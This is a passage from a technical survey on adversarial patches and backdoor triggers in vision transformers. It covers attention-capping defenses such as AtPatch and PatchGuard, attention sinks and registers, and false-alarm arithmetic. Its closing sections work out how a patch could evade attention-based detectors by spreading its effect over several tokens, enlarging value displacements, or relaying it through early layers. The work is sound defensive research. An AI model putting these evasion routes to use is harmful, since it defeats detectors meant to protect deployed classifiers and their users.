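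Zheng, Li and Liu (2026), in *Manipulating the Mind's Eye*, likewise caused classification errors in ViTs with imperceptible perturbations that deliberately dispersed attention.

### Why no token has to stand out

The influence formula explains how such attacks can work when no token receives much attention. For a small change to any number of tokens, a head's output changes by

$$\mathrm{d}o=\sum_j a_j\left[\mathrm{d}v_j+(v_j-o)\,\mathrm{d}s_j\right],$$

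where $a_j$, $v_j$ and $s_j$ are the weight, value and logit of token *j*. If an attacker changes only one token's content and the query stays fixed, only one term remains, and a small weight keeps it small. If the attacker changes every token, all the terms remain, and their weights add up to 1.

In the earlier worked example, the head's output had to shift by 2. A single token with an even share of attention would have needed a displacement of 394, far beyond the limit of 8. If the values of all the tokens move together, each needs to move by only 2, however the attention is distributed. If all twelve heads contribute equally, a shift of 0.17 per head is enough. Small changes in many logits can add to the effect without giving any token an unusual weight, and later layers can increase it further.

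The value changes have to point in a similar direction, so the attacker needs optimization. If 197 values moved in independent random directions, their average would be about a fourteenth as large as a typical single change. This cancellation may partly explain why random noise of equal strength barely affected DETR.

The same pattern appears when an attack changes only part of an image. Gu and colleagues limited attacks on DeiT-small to a faint change of 8/255 per pixel and varied the area attacked. The attacks fooled the model on 4.1% of images when they covered one square, 38.7% when they covered four, and 100% when they covered 49. Attacking a larger area compensated for the small change per pixel, although Gu and colleagues don't report how attention changed.

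Fu and colleagues instead fixed the number of altered pixels at 0.5% of the image and let each of those pixels change freely. DeiT-S kept 7.89% accuracy when all the altered pixels were in one square, and 3.57% when they were spread over the whole image, at little more than one per square. The attack was a variant of Patch-Fool, which normally rewards attention to the attacked squares. But when an attack can alter every square, that reward can hardly increase, because nearly all attention already goes to those squares.

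The coupling therefore applies mainly when an attacker can change only a few tokens, but by any amount, and those tokens can influence the prediction only through attention. A larger patch can spread the required attention weight over more tokens. With 28 tokens, roughly the area of the invisible patches, the average weight per token in the worked example would be 0.009. This is less than twice what each token would get if attention were uniform, so a defender who looks for unusually high attention may find little.

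## Defenses that cap or remove highly attended tokens

If an adversarial patch usually needs a lot of attention to change a prediction, a defender can look for tokens that receive too much and reduce their attention weights. The defender can do this during inference, without retraining the model.

### The suppression procedure

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the layers and heads to inspect and read their attention weights.
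2. Compute how much attention each token receives, for example as a column sum.
3. Select the tokens with the highest scores, or all tokens above a threshold.
4. Lower the attention weights on the selected tokens.
5. Finish the forward pass with the new weights.

In step 3, a defender who always removes the four most attended tokens loses 2% of the squares in every clean image, and those squares may matter most for the model's prediction. A threshold leaves most clean images unchanged, but an attacker who knows the threshold can optimize a patch to stay just below it.

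In step 4, the defender can cap a weight at a maximum, replace it with a value typical of clean images, or mask the token, which sets its weight to zero.

If the defender finds a patch in layer 6 and suppresses its token from then on, the first five layers have already mixed the patch's content into other tokens. Lowering the token's attention column in layer 6 doesn't remove that content. The defender can instead run the model again and suppress the token from the first layer, which roughly doubles the computation.

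Attention in late layers is also less useful to a defender trying to locate the patch, because tokens there have absorbed so much information from each other that they no longer correspond closely to single squares of the image. For the same reason, Fu and colleagues use attention in the fifth layer to choose which square to attack.

### How much a cap limits

Suppose the class token gives a patched token a weight of 0.60 in one head, and the patched token's value displacement has length 5. The patched token contributes 0.60 × 5 = 3.0 to the head's output. If the displacement stays the same, capping the weight at 0.05 reduces the contribution to 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, a twelfth of the original.

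The other tokens shared 0.40 of the attention. The defense multiplies each of their weights by 0.95/0.40, or 2.375, so that all the weights add up to 1 again. Subtracting 3.35 from the patched token's logit before the softmax gives the same result, because the softmax does the rescaling. Without rescaling, the other tokens would outweigh the patched one by only 8 to 1 instead of 19 to 1, and the weights would add up to 0.45.

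Rescaling can't restore what the patch covers. If the model recognized a dog mainly from its face and the patch hides the face, even perfect suppression leaves the model without that information.

The cap also applies to each token in each head separately, so it doesn't directly limit their combined effect. In the earlier worked example, the displacement was at most 8 and an error required a total shift of 2. A cap of 0.05 limits the shift from one token in one head to 0.4. But if all twelve heads push in the same direction, their shifts can add up to 4.8, and the cap would have to be about 0.02 to keep the total below 2. If the patch covers 20 tokens, they can receive all the attention in a head without any of them exceeding 0.05.

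### Changing the attention operation

Some defenses, such as Smoothed Attention from Gu and colleagues, change how attention works for every image instead of selecting suspicious tokens first. *Defending against Adversarial Patches with Robust Self-Attention* (Mu and Wagner, 2021) had also proposed making self-attention robust to patches.

One way to do this, taken from robust statistics, is to replace the weighted mean in a head's output with a weighted median. A single extreme value can move a mean a long way. Take a one-dimensional head in which all the clean tokens have the value 1 and a patched token has the value 9. If the patched token has a weight of 0.40, the weighted mean is 4.2, but the weighted median is still 1. At a weight of 0.60, the mean is 5.8 and the median is 9. The weighted median therefore protects the head only while the patch receives less than half of its attention.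 A defense that weights all tokens equally doesn't have this limit, but it discards the information in the attention weights.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Defending Against Universal Patch Attacks by Restricting Token Attention in Vision Transformers* that adversarial patches usually produce very long token vectors in the shallow layers, and that these vectors attract abnormal attention. Their defense restricts the attention matrix to reduce the influence of the patch region. In their tests on ImageNet, it made ViTs more robust to white-box universal patches (single patches that work on many images) and kept a satisfactory accuracy on clean images.

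Three members of the team had already worked on a related defense for convolutional networks. That defense, described in *Defending Against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2021), directly limits the length of the feature vectors.

In a standard ViT, length alone can't explain why a token draws attention, because layer normalization brings all tokens to a similar length before the model computes their keys. A long vector could still help the attacker, because it changes direction less when a layer adds an update to it. An update of length 10 at right angles to a token of length 10 turns it by 45 degrees, but the same update turns a token of length 100 by only about 6 degrees. A patch with a long vector might therefore keep pointing in a direction that draws attention for several layers. This is a guess, but measuring the angle between a patched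 token's vectors in successive layers would test it.

A defense based on attention may also work especially well against universal patches. To work on many images, a patch has to exploit something those images have in common, and a direction shared by their queries is a likely candidate. A patch optimized for a single image can also exploit weaknesses particular to that image, so a defense that stops universal patches may not stop it.

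### Patches that act in only a few layers

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Defending Patched-based Adversarial Attacks for Vision Transformer*, studied patches that target attention, which could reduce a ViT's accuracy to 0% while covering 1–3% of the image. They observed that the patches become active in only a few layers and "become lazy during attention updating". They also analyzed theoretically how such a small patch disrupts the whole model, and used their findings to build a simple detector that found more than 95% of adversarial patches.

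Averaging attention over layers can hide a patch that acts in only a few of them. A token with a weight of 0.60 in one layer and 0.005 in the other eleven averages 0.055, less than a tenth of its peak. Using the highest weight instead avoids this, but gives ordinary tokens more chances to cause a false alarm. A ViT-B/16 has 144 attention tables per image. If each one independently produced a false alarm on 0.1% of clean images, 13% of clean images would trigger at least one.

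False alarms matter because most images that a deployed model sees probably contain no patch. Suppose one image in 1,000 has a patch, and a detector finds 95% of the patches but also flags 1% of the clean images. More than 90% of its alarms would be false. The defender also still has to reject each flagged image, or suppress the patch and classify what remains, because the detector doesn't provide the correct label.

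Detection rates from 2023 also say little about newer attacks that use a decoy to draw attention away from the harmful patch.

### AtPatch: restoring ordinary attention

Weng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AtPatch*, provide detailed evidence on what happens when a defense corrects excessive attention at inference. They defend against backdoors rather than adversarial patches, but their method follows the suppression procedure closely. (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, in *PurMM*, also use attention to remove backdoors at test time, in language models that accept images.)

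They began with a ViT trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a backdoor called BadNets that responds to a fixed trigger pattern. On 100 images where the attack had worked, they set the attention columns of the trigger's tokens to zero, and only 3 attacks still worked. When they instead zeroed the columns of other tokens, one at a time, an average of 99.3 still worked. The weights in the trigger's columns averaged 0.71.

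This shows that the trigger acts through attention, but not that it needs high attention. A token with zero attention can't pass its content to any other token, so zeroing the trigger's columns would probably stop the attack even if the attack needed only a small weight. A more informative test would lower the trigger's attention to an ordinary level, and the full AtPatch method comes close to this.

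The defender first has to train a detector, usually without knowing the trigger. AtPatch reconstructs the trigger by searching for the smallest change that reliably moves clean images into a suspected target class, then adds it to clean images. It averages each layer's attention over the heads and trains a small network to recognize the columns that belong to the trigger.

At inference, the detector gives every column in every layer a probability of being abnormal. If any probability exceeds 0.1, AtPatch replaces the flagged column with its average from clean images. For receiving token *i* and flagged token *k*, it then multiplies the other weights in the row by

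$$\frac{1-Q_{ik}}{1-A_{ik}},$$

where $A_{ik}$ is the old weight and $Q_{ik}$ the clean average. If the old weight is 0.60 and the average is 0.05, this factor is 2.375, the same as in the capping example. If the detector flags nothing, the model's attention stays as it was.

Weng and colleagues tested three backdoor attacks on each of three models: a ViT for MNIST, a Swin Transformer for small pictures of clothing, and a T2T-ViT for CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. They compared AtPatch with three defenses that remove or adjust neurons. Attack success is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the attacker's class.

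| Defense, average of nine tests | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.92 | 98.83 |
| Fine-Pruning | 75.41 | 8.28 |
| CARE | 68.58 | 7.62 |
| IDNN | 73.14 | 9.50 |
| AtPatch | 88.85 | 0.46 |

AtPatch leaves the trigger in the image, and the trigger's token still gets about as much attention as its position usually does. Yet the attacks nearly always fail, which is good evidence that these backdoors need unusually high attention. The figures don't show how often the model then classifies the image correctly, because an image no longer assigned to the attacker's class could still be assigned to another wrong class.

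Rescaling reduced the success rate of BadNets on CIFAR-10 from 22.37% to 0.6%. Weng and colleagues explain that without rescaling, the other tokens would keep the low weights they had when the trigger dominated, so the trigger would still stand out. They also replaced the detector with a random choice of one to three columns. One attack on MNIST then succeeded 89.3% of the time, compared with 0.9% with the full method, so changing attention at random isn't enough.

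In the three image tests for which Weng and colleagues report false positives, the detector flagged something in 2.0%, 5.9% and 8.2% of clean attention maps. If errors at the highest rate occurred independently in each of twelve layers, 64% of clean images would have at least one. Clean accuracy still barely falls, probably because replacing an ordinary column with its clean average changes little. Masking the column to zero might do more harm.

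The defense is unlikely to be too slow to use. Without it, the models took 0.5 milliseconds per image on average. The check adds 0.1 milliseconds when it finds nothing, and detection and correction together add 0.8.

AtPatch's results may not carry over to adversarial patches. The defender can reconstruct a backdoor's trigger in advance, but an attacker can optimize a new adversarial patch for every image and put it anywhere. A detector trained on MNIST still worked on the clothing pictures, where attack success was 1.13%, so it can handle new images. But Weng and colleagues say a new trigger may require new examples and retraining. If every patch counts as a new trigger, the defender can't retrain in time.

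Weng and colleagues didn't test adaptive attacks. They argue that evading AtPatch would be hard because an attacker can change attention only indirectly, through the input. This is an obstacle for an attacker who can't see the model's attention, but a white-box attacker can use gradients to compute how each pixel affects it. The attacks from 2022 used these gradients to raise attention, and an adaptive attack could use them to lower it. Weng and colleagues suggest combining several different detectors to make evasion harder.

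### PatchGuard: spreading attention during training

A defender could also train the model to spread its attention more evenly. *PatchGuard* does this for anomaly detection, where a model learns what normal images look like and has to find defects or signs of disease. Despite its name, the method addresses faint changes to the whole image rather than adversarial patches.

Its theory begins with the *attention degree*, the average number of tokens that each token attends to. Let *X* hold the clean tokens of a layer, $\hat X$ the attacked ones, *S* the clean attention weights and Δ*S* the change in those weights. If the attacker wants to change the layer's output by *R*, the difference between the clean and the attacked tokens has to be

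$$X-\hat X=W_V^{+}\left(R+W_V\hat X\,\Delta S\right)S^{+},$$

where the plus sign marks a pseudo-inverse, which undoes a matrix as far as possible. If every token attends only to itself, $S^+$ changes nothing. When tokens attend to each other, $S^+$ can stretch the required change, so *PatchGuard* concludes that an attacker typically needs a larger perturbation.

The argument is suggestive but not a proof. Suppose two tokens each give themselves a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.4. To move their outputs by 1 in opposite directions, the attacker has to move each value by 5, because mixing the values cancels most of the change. But to move both outputs by 1 in the same direction, the attacker only has to move each value by 1, just as if the tokens didn't attend to each other. Spreading attention therefore protects against only some changes. *PatchGuard*'s inequality also gives an upper limit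 on the size of the perturbation, and a higher upper limit doesn't mean that the attacker needs a larger perturbation.

The measurements are more convincing. The link between wider attention and less damage on brain scans also appeared in a model that had undergone adversarial training. *PatchGuard* provides stronger evidence by changing the attention deliberately. During training, it adds the penalty

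$$P(x)=\frac{1}{\sum_{i,j,k}A_{ijk}\,\mathbb{1}(A_{ijk}\le\delta)},$$

where *i* runs over heads, *j* over receiving tokens and *k* over the tokens they attend to, all in the last layer. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ keeps only weights no larger than δ, which is the even share. For a single row, perfectly even attention gives a penalty of 1. If one token takes 0.90 and the rest share the remainder evenly, the penalty is 10. The perturbations used in adversarial training maximize the whole loss, including this penalty, so the model also practices on images that push its attention to concentrate.

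Comparing training with and without the penalty isolates its effect. The table gives the AUROC for detecting anomalous images, where random guessing scores 50% and perfect ranking scores 100%. The attack took 1,000 gradient steps and could change each pixel by up to 8/255. BraTS2021 contains brain scans, and the other datasets contain photographs of manufactured objects.

| Dataset | Clean, no penalty | Clean, with penalty | Attacked, no penalty | Attacked, with penalty |
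|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 89.3 | 88.1 | 60.7 | 71.1 |
| VisA | 90.1 | 88.5 | 62.9 | 74.3 |
| BTAD | 88.6 | 85.3 | 74.3 | 82.1 |
| BraTS2021 | 95.2 | 94.3 | 72.0 | 81.0 |

The penalty raises scores under attack by 8 to 11 points and lowers scores on clean images by 1 to 3. Weighting the penalty five times as heavily lowers clean scores by 9 to 15 points compared with no penalty, and also loses some of the robustness. Several other attacks reduced scores by only a few points more than the attack in the table, but they targeted the anomaly scores rather than attention itself.

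Wider attention may not help against an adversarial patch, because of how the softmax works. When all 196 competing tokens have a logit of 0, as in the earlier calculation, a patch needs a logit of 5.28 to take half of the attention. If one useful token instead receives 90% of the attention in the clean image, its logit has to be about 7.5, and the patch needs 7.6 to take half. In this example, the head with wider attention is easier to capture because no clean token competes strongly.

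Training might compensate for this by making the logits less sensitive to the input, since large logits concentrate attention. But a patch can change its token far more than the 8/255 perturbations used in training, and the penalty acts only on the last layer. Testing whether training compensates would require optimizing unrestricted patches against models trained with and without the penalty.

Research on natural image damage also supports making attention more stable. In *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers*, Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023) found that ViTs tend to rely on a few tokens and that noise or blur can greatly change which ones. They call this *token overfocusing* and developed training techniques to reduce it. Relying on fewer tokens makes a model more vulnerable when those tokens are damaged, including when a patch covers one of them, but this is a different problem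 from a patch that draws attention to itself.

### When suppression fails

Suppression depends on checking the right layer, and the attacks on DeiT-B showed that checking only the last layer isn't always enough. AtPatch checks every layer, so it is less likely to miss a patch that acts in only a few of them, but it also has more chances to flag something in a clean image.

AtPatch averages attention across heads before detection. This worked for triggers that received very high attention, but it could hide a token that stands out in only one head. Inspecting the heads separately avoids this but requires separate thresholds, because some heads normally concentrate their attention much more than others.

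The defender also has to suppress enough tokens, since even a 16×16 patch affects several of them when it isn't aligned with the grid. *STRAP-ViT* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) selects tokens by their statistical properties instead of their attention, but it also has to decide how many to transform. It sets the minimum number so that the transformed tokens cover at least half of the patch. This requires a rough idea of the patch's size, and a defender who allows for large patches loses more of the image whenever the patch is small.

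Finally, the patched token has to receive more attention than ordinary tokens, or suppression can make the attack stronger. Suppose an ordinary token receives 0.50 of the attention in a head, the patched token 0.20, and all the others combined 0.30. A defense that removes only the most attended token and rescales the rest doubles the patched token's weight to 0.40.

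## Highly attended tokens in ordinary images

In images without an adversarial patch, some tokens receive as much attention as a patched token would. Some of these lie on the object the model has to recognize. Others are attention sinks, which lie on blank background and receive a lot of attention although they carry little image content. A defense that suppresses the most attended tokens will suppress both object tokens and sinks.

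### Where sinks form

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab et al., 2023) describes bright spots in empty parts of the attention maps of DINOv2, a ViT trained without labels. It traces the spots to tokens whose output vectors were about ten times longer than usual. In the largest DINOv2 model, most token vectors were shorter than 100, but 2.37% were longer than 150. This model cuts a 224×224 image into 256 squares, so 2.37% is about six tokens per image.

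The long tokens separate from the rest around layer 15 of 40, and only after the first third of training. Of six DINOv2 sizes, only the three largest developed them. DeiT-III, which learns from labels, and OpenCLIP, which learns from captions, already had them at the base size, while the original DINO had none. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues repeated the work in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) and also found long tokens in the small version of DeiT-III, so model size alone doesn't determine whether they appear.

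Highly attended tokens usually appear on patches that look almost the same as their neighbors, such as plain sky or wall. They are also more common near the border of the image than in the center.

To find out what these tokens encode, Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on one token at a time. The classifiers identified a token's position in the grid in 41.7% of cases for ordinary tokens, but only 22.8% for long ones. Long tokens held more information about the whole image than ordinary ones. A classifier identified the type of aircraft in a photograph with 79.1% accuracy from a long token, compared with 17.1% from an ordinary token and 87.3% from the class token. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the model discards the local content of redundant squares and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need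 More Than Registers*, interpret this as a shortcut they call lazy aggregation, where the model represents the meaning of the image through irrelevant background squares.

### The neurons behind them

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid et al., 2025) identifies the source of the long tokens. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, they appear right after the MLP of layer 6, and the class token starts attending heavily to them at the same point. Fewer than ten neurons in that MLP respond strongly at these tokens across many images. In DINOv2-L, the same happens at layer 17, with fewer than 25 neurons.

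These neurons also determine where the sink forms. When Jiang and colleagues copied each neuron's highest activation to a chosen square and set the neuron to zero everywhere else, the long vector and the class token's attention both moved to that square. Doing this with random neurons had hardly any effect.

They used the method against typographic attacks, in which a misleading word written on an object makes the model classify the word instead. Moving the sinks onto the text reduced the attack's success rate from 50.5% to 7.5%, about the same as painting over the text (7.6%). The paper doesn't report attention weights for this test. If the text squares drew the class token's attention, as moved sinks did in OpenCLIP, they became harmless while receiving more attention than before. That would be clear evidence against the idea that high attention is sufficient for an attack.

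Highly attended tokens don't always have long vectors. Baxevanakis and colleagues show attention maps of DINOv2-L in which one spot dominates, even though that token's final vector is not unusually long. This may be partly because the final vector is measured after the last layer, where Jiang and colleagues found that this model's longest vectors shrink. A defender who uses vector length as an easily computed substitute for attention could therefore miss attention sinks.

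### What registers change

Darcet and colleagues address this by giving the model a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any square of the image. The model learns them during training, like the class token, and discards them after the last layer. The long vectors then appear in the registers instead of the image tokens. One register is enough to remove the visible spots. Darcet and colleagues normally used four, which add less than 2% to the computation.

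Adding registers hardly changes accuracy on ImageNet. In the reproduction by Baxevanakis and colleagues, registers raised it by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points across four sizes of DINOv2. The benefit is much larger for tasks that depend on clean local features. On one dataset, a method for finding objects without labels correctly located 55.4% of them using DINOv2 with registers, compared with 35.3% using DINOv2 without registers.

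Jiang and colleagues get most of this without retraining, by adding one empty token at inference and moving the sinks into it. OpenCLIP ViT-B/16's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, measured by matching images to class names, stayed at 71.3%.

However, registers move sinks rather than remove them. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* that the registers of DINOv2-G take over most of the attention that had gone to sinks among the image tokens and the class token.

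### Much attention, little content

A token's influence depends on its value vector as well as the attention it receives, so a sink can receive nearly all of a head's attention and pass on almost nothing. A head's attention weights must sum to one even when the head has nothing useful to add, and concentrating them on a token with a near-zero value vector keeps the head's output small.

Fesser and colleagues prove that a head which stays silent in this way needs such a token. If a sink *s* receives at least 1 − ε of the attention, no value is longer than $V_{\max}$, and the head's output is no longer than δ, then

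$$\lVert v_s\rVert\le\frac{\delta+\epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}.$$

If the sink receives an attention weight of 0.90, the longest value vector has length 8, and the output has length at most 0.1, then the sink's value vector can't be longer than 1.0.

In DINOv2-G, Fesser and colleagues found many sinks of this kind in the early and middle layers, with values less than a fifth of the usual length. Sinks in deeper layers, which they call broadcast sinks, had values of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector to every token that attended to them. Replacing a broadcast sink's value with one from another image did much less damage than replacing it with an ordinary token's value, so the sink's contribution seems to be largely the same from image to image.

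The two factors can vary separately, as they do in OpenCLIP. Darcet and colleagues saw the sinks as spots in the background of the model's key and query maps, but not in its value map.

A sink with a near-zero value can still be unsafe to remove. In the earlier example, a token with a weight of 0.90 and a value of zero cut the length of a head's output from 8 to 0.8. If that token is a sink, later layers normally receive an output of length 0.8. Masking the sink and rescaling the other weights raises the length to 8, and capping the sink's weight at 0.05 instead still raises it to 7.6. Without rescaling, the length would stay at 0.8, but AtPatch needed rescaling to work against one of the backdoors it was tested on.

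Fesser and colleagues' interventions are consistent with this calculation. For sinks with near-zero values, setting the value to exactly zero barely changed the model's final image tokens, while removing the attention to the sink changed them much more.

### Objects receive attention for a different reason

When a Vision Transformer attends to an object, its prediction usually depends on that object's tokens. Wyatt, Willoughby and colleagues (2026), in *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token*, measured this dependence directly by keeping a random 10% of an image's tokens, in compact blocks, and repeating this 1,000 times per image. They calculated a token's impact as the average probability of the predicted class when the token was kept minus the average when it was removed. In seven of the eight models tested, the ranking of tokens by impact was similar whichever layer they pruned at,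 and most of the impact came from the object's tokens.

A defender can often tell a sink from an object because the object's tokens carry local content, and removing them lowers the probability of the predicted class. An adversarial patch is harder to tell from an object, because removing a working patch also lowers that probability, and the defender doesn't know whether the predicted class is correct.

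In robot control, this problem arises with the robot itself. The defense in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) checks for conflicts between the camera image and the robot's internal measurements of its position. When it traces a conflict back to parts of the image, both the patch and the real robot score highly. It therefore determines where the robot should appear and excludes that region before masking. An image classifier has no comparable second source for the object's location.

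### How many alarms are real

In the earlier example, 1 in 1,000 images had a patch, and a detector that found 95% of the patches and flagged 1% of clean images gave mostly false alarms. Suppose the detector instead flags 5% of clean images. Out of 100,000 images, it then flags 95 of the 100 with a patch and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about 2% of its alarms are right.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be right. The share of correct alarms also depends on how common attacks are. If one image in ten carried a patch, 68% of the same detector's alarms would be right.

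Attention sinks make it hard to keep the false-alarm rate low. If the six or so high-norm tokens in a typical DINOv2-G image all drew heavy attention, a simple attention threshold could flag nearly every clean image. A rule that always removes the four most attended tokens might remove four sinks and leave the adversarial patch in place.

### What masking an ordinary token costs

A false alarm does little harm if masking the flagged token costs nothing. The measured costs range from almost none to a collapse of the model's predictions:

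| What researchers removed | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Activations that create sinks, set to zero | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | Zero-shot accuracy drops by about 20% |
| The same activations, moved to an extra token | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | No loss |
| Class token and registers | DINOv3 | Predictions collapse |
| The 75% of image tokens with the least impact | DINOv3 | About 98% of predictions stay the same |

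The first two rows come from Jiang and colleagues and the last two from Wyatt and colleagues. The third row doesn't isolate the effect of the registers, because that test also removed the class token. None of these tests masks a few highly attended tokens in an otherwise intact image, as a patch defense would, so such a defense could reduce performance less.

SigLIP 2 has no class token or registers, so pruning can remove its sinks. Its background squares seemed to matter a lot, probably because random draws that kept a sink did better than those that lost it. When Wyatt and colleagues protected the five tokens with the largest norms from pruning, the impact outside the object's bounding box fell by up to 62%.

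This loss doesn't always occur. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) finds that in vision-language models with full attention, removing a sink among the image tokens barely changes the answers. The freed attention goes to a sink in the text rather than to the object in question. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that selectively masking sinks improves results on some tasks.

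Masking the object harms predictions more when the evidence for it is concentrated in a few tokens. In DINOv3, predictions were much more robust to random token removal for classes whose evidence was spread widely over the image (a correlation of 0.86 across classes). For example, a jigsaw puzzle that fills the image can still be recognized after many tokens are removed, while recognizing a screwdriver may depend on a few.

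How a defender suppresses a token can also affect the model's accuracy. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, studied the few extremely large numbers in the vectors of sink tokens. Setting four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B cut its average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their usual values left it at 68.94%. They report that such activations also act as fixed biases in ViTs. This is a reason to replace a suspicious token's attention with a typical value, as AtPatch does, rather than mask it to zero.

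### Telling sinks from patches

A defender can set a separate threshold for each model, layer and head, since no single number would work for all of them. Even the cutoff for a long vector was 150 in DINOv2-L and 75 in OpenCLIP. Heads differ even more. Fesser and colleagues found that some heads in DINOv2-L have a sink in nearly 80% of images, while others never have one. Sinks also move with depth, from the class token in early layers to image tokens in later ones.

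The threshold should also come from the highest score in each clean image, not from all tokens pooled. Baxevanakis and colleagues define outliers as the top 2% of a model's tokens, which is reasonable for studying them. Used as an alarm threshold, however, that cutoff would flag an average of about four tokens per image of 196 squares, even in a model without sinks. A threshold based on each image's maximum avoids this, but it misses any adversarial patch that scores below the strongest ordinary sink.

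Comparing each square with its average attention in clean images works poorly for sinks, because they move from image to image. Suppose a sink lands on a given square in 5% of images with a weight of 0.50, and the square otherwise gets 0.005. The average is about 0.03, so an ordinary sink would look abnormal whenever it appears there, at about 17 times the average. Comparing each head's sorted weights would avoid this, because sorting removes position.

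Attention as a whole can still reveal an attack that disturbs it strongly. The attention-based version of *ViTGuard* (2024) separated Patch-Fool images from clean ones almost perfectly in every layer but the first. This was an easy case because Patch-Fool is explicitly optimized to attract attention. A newer attack with a decoy patch might also disturb attention enough to be detected, but the detector would point to the wrong patch.

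A defender could also check a suspicious token's value vector and treat the token as benign if the vector is near zero, as it is for many attention sinks. An attacker who imitated such a sink would have to give up most of the harmful content in the patch's value vector. The patch could still suppress the output of attention heads that the prediction needs, so this check wouldn't be enough on its own.

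The simplest remedy is to use a model with registers and exclude the registers and the class token from the detector's scores. An attacker can't place pixels on these tokens, so they can't be the adversarial patch. They must stay in the softmax because the model depends on them. The detector should score each image token by its share of the remaining attention. If these excluded tokens take 0.70 of a row's attention, an image token with a weight of 0.10 has a third of the rest.

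Training a model to have no sinks at all is more difficult. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists several methods, including a softmax that can output exact zeros and gates that let a head switch off its own output. When Fesser and colleagues tried gates in a ViT-L, sinks with near-zero values fell from 0.25 per image to none, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. Adding a pathway for sharing information without any token reduced broadcast sinks to 0.53 per image. Gates alone could therefore cause more false alarms in a patch detector.

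## How a patch can cause an error without standing out in attention

Registers and separate thresholds for each head help a defender tell attention sinks from patches, but only if the patch's token crosses a threshold. In one head, a single patched token can shift the output by at most its attention weight times its value displacement. An attacker can therefore succeed with less attention by making the displacement larger, using more tokens, or letting other tokens carry the effect through later layers. Some models also read out their predictions or compute attention in ways that this bound doesn't cover. Researchers have observed some of these effects in real models, but several of the cases below follow only from the formula.

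### A larger value displacement

In the worked example, an error requires a shift of 2, and the largest possible displacement of a patched token is 8. A large displacement can make the required attention moderate, but even at 8 the token needs a weight of 0.25, about fifty times the even share.

Values differ a lot between tokens, at least in language models. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the length of a token's value vector in BERT, after the output projection, typically stayed within 22% of the average for its head, but in the most variable head it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) reports that tokens with little attention in GPT-2 can have much longer value vectors than tokens with a lot. A token with an attention weight of 0.1 and a value of length 20 adds a vector of length 2 to the output, twice as long as the vector added by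 a token that receives all the attention but has a value of length 1.

How well attention predicts a token's contribution also depends on the model. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* finds that in vision-language models with full attention, sinks take 29–77% of the attention within the image but supply only 3–16% of the length of the head's output. Removing their contribution barely changes the output's direction (cosine of at least 0.98). In Gemma-4, however, tokens with the same attention pattern supply most of the output, and removing them changes its direction sharply (cosine of 0.02–0.67).

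A token's effect also depends on the direction of its value vector. *Contribution Weights* (2026) finds that in the language model Llama-8B, the value vectors of attention sinks point against those of ordinary tokens, so the two partly cancel. A head's output vector is therefore shortest when the sink receives well under 100% of the attention.

By the same arithmetic, a patch could cancel a head's output at a moderate attention weight. Suppose the other tokens' mean value vector has length 2 and the patched token's value vector has length 6 in the opposite direction. The displacement is then 8, and at a weight of 0.25 the output is 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 6 = 0. If the patched token's value were zero, the same weight would only shorten the output from 2 to 1.5.

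All these measurements come from ordinary tokens in models that nobody was attacking. For adversarial patches, this case is derived from the formula.

### Several tokens at once

Suppose a 32×32-pixel patch covers exactly four squares, and each of the four tokens receives 6.25% of the attention in a head. A detector with a threshold of 10% flags none of them, but together they account for 25% of the weight in the head's output. If all four have a displacement of 8 in the same direction, the output shifts by 4 × 0.0625 × 8 = 2, which is enough to cause an error in the worked example.

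Each token also needs a lower logit when the patch covers several tokens. If all the other tokens have a logit of 0, one adversarial token needs a logit of 4.2 to get 25% of the attention, while four need only 2.8 each to get the same total. A defense that masks the most attended of the four tokens and rescales the remaining attention would still leave the patch with 20%.

This works only if the four displacements point in the same direction. If they were at right angles to each other, the combined shift would be 1 instead of 2. The attacker also needs to control enough pixels, because a 16×16 patch spread over four squares covers only part of each.

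A defender can add up the attention on neighboring squares. A 14×14 grid has 169 windows of 2×2 squares, and one of them would contain the whole 25%. But objects also cover neighboring squares, so the sums rise for clean images too. The window has to fit the patch's shape, and an attacker could keep each window's total lower by using two separate patches.

The closest observed example is the robot controller in *DRIFT*. The patch touched nine image tokens, which together received 28–33% of the attention from the word "bowl". That averages 3.1–3.7% per token, well below a 10% threshold but still eight or nine times what each token would receive if attention were spread evenly. One token in one head may have received much more than this average.

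### An effect carried by other tokens

Once the tokens for other image squares have incorporated a patch's content in an early layer, the class token can get that content from them, and no token needs to attend to the patch in later layers.

Suppose that in each of the first five layers, every token attends to the patched token with a weight of 0.05 in every head, and that the displacement is 8. Each layer then shifts every head's output by 0.4. If these shifts all point the same way and carry over unchanged, they add up to 2 after five layers. From then on, the class token picks up the shift whichever tokens it attends to. A detector with a 10% threshold would flag nothing in these layers, because the weight on the patched token is only 5%.

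A detector that sums the attention each token receives would do better, because the patched token's column sum in those five layers would be about 118, compared with an average of 12. Relaying the effect therefore evades detectors that inspect only late layers or only the class token's row, but not necessarily those that measure total attention in early layers.

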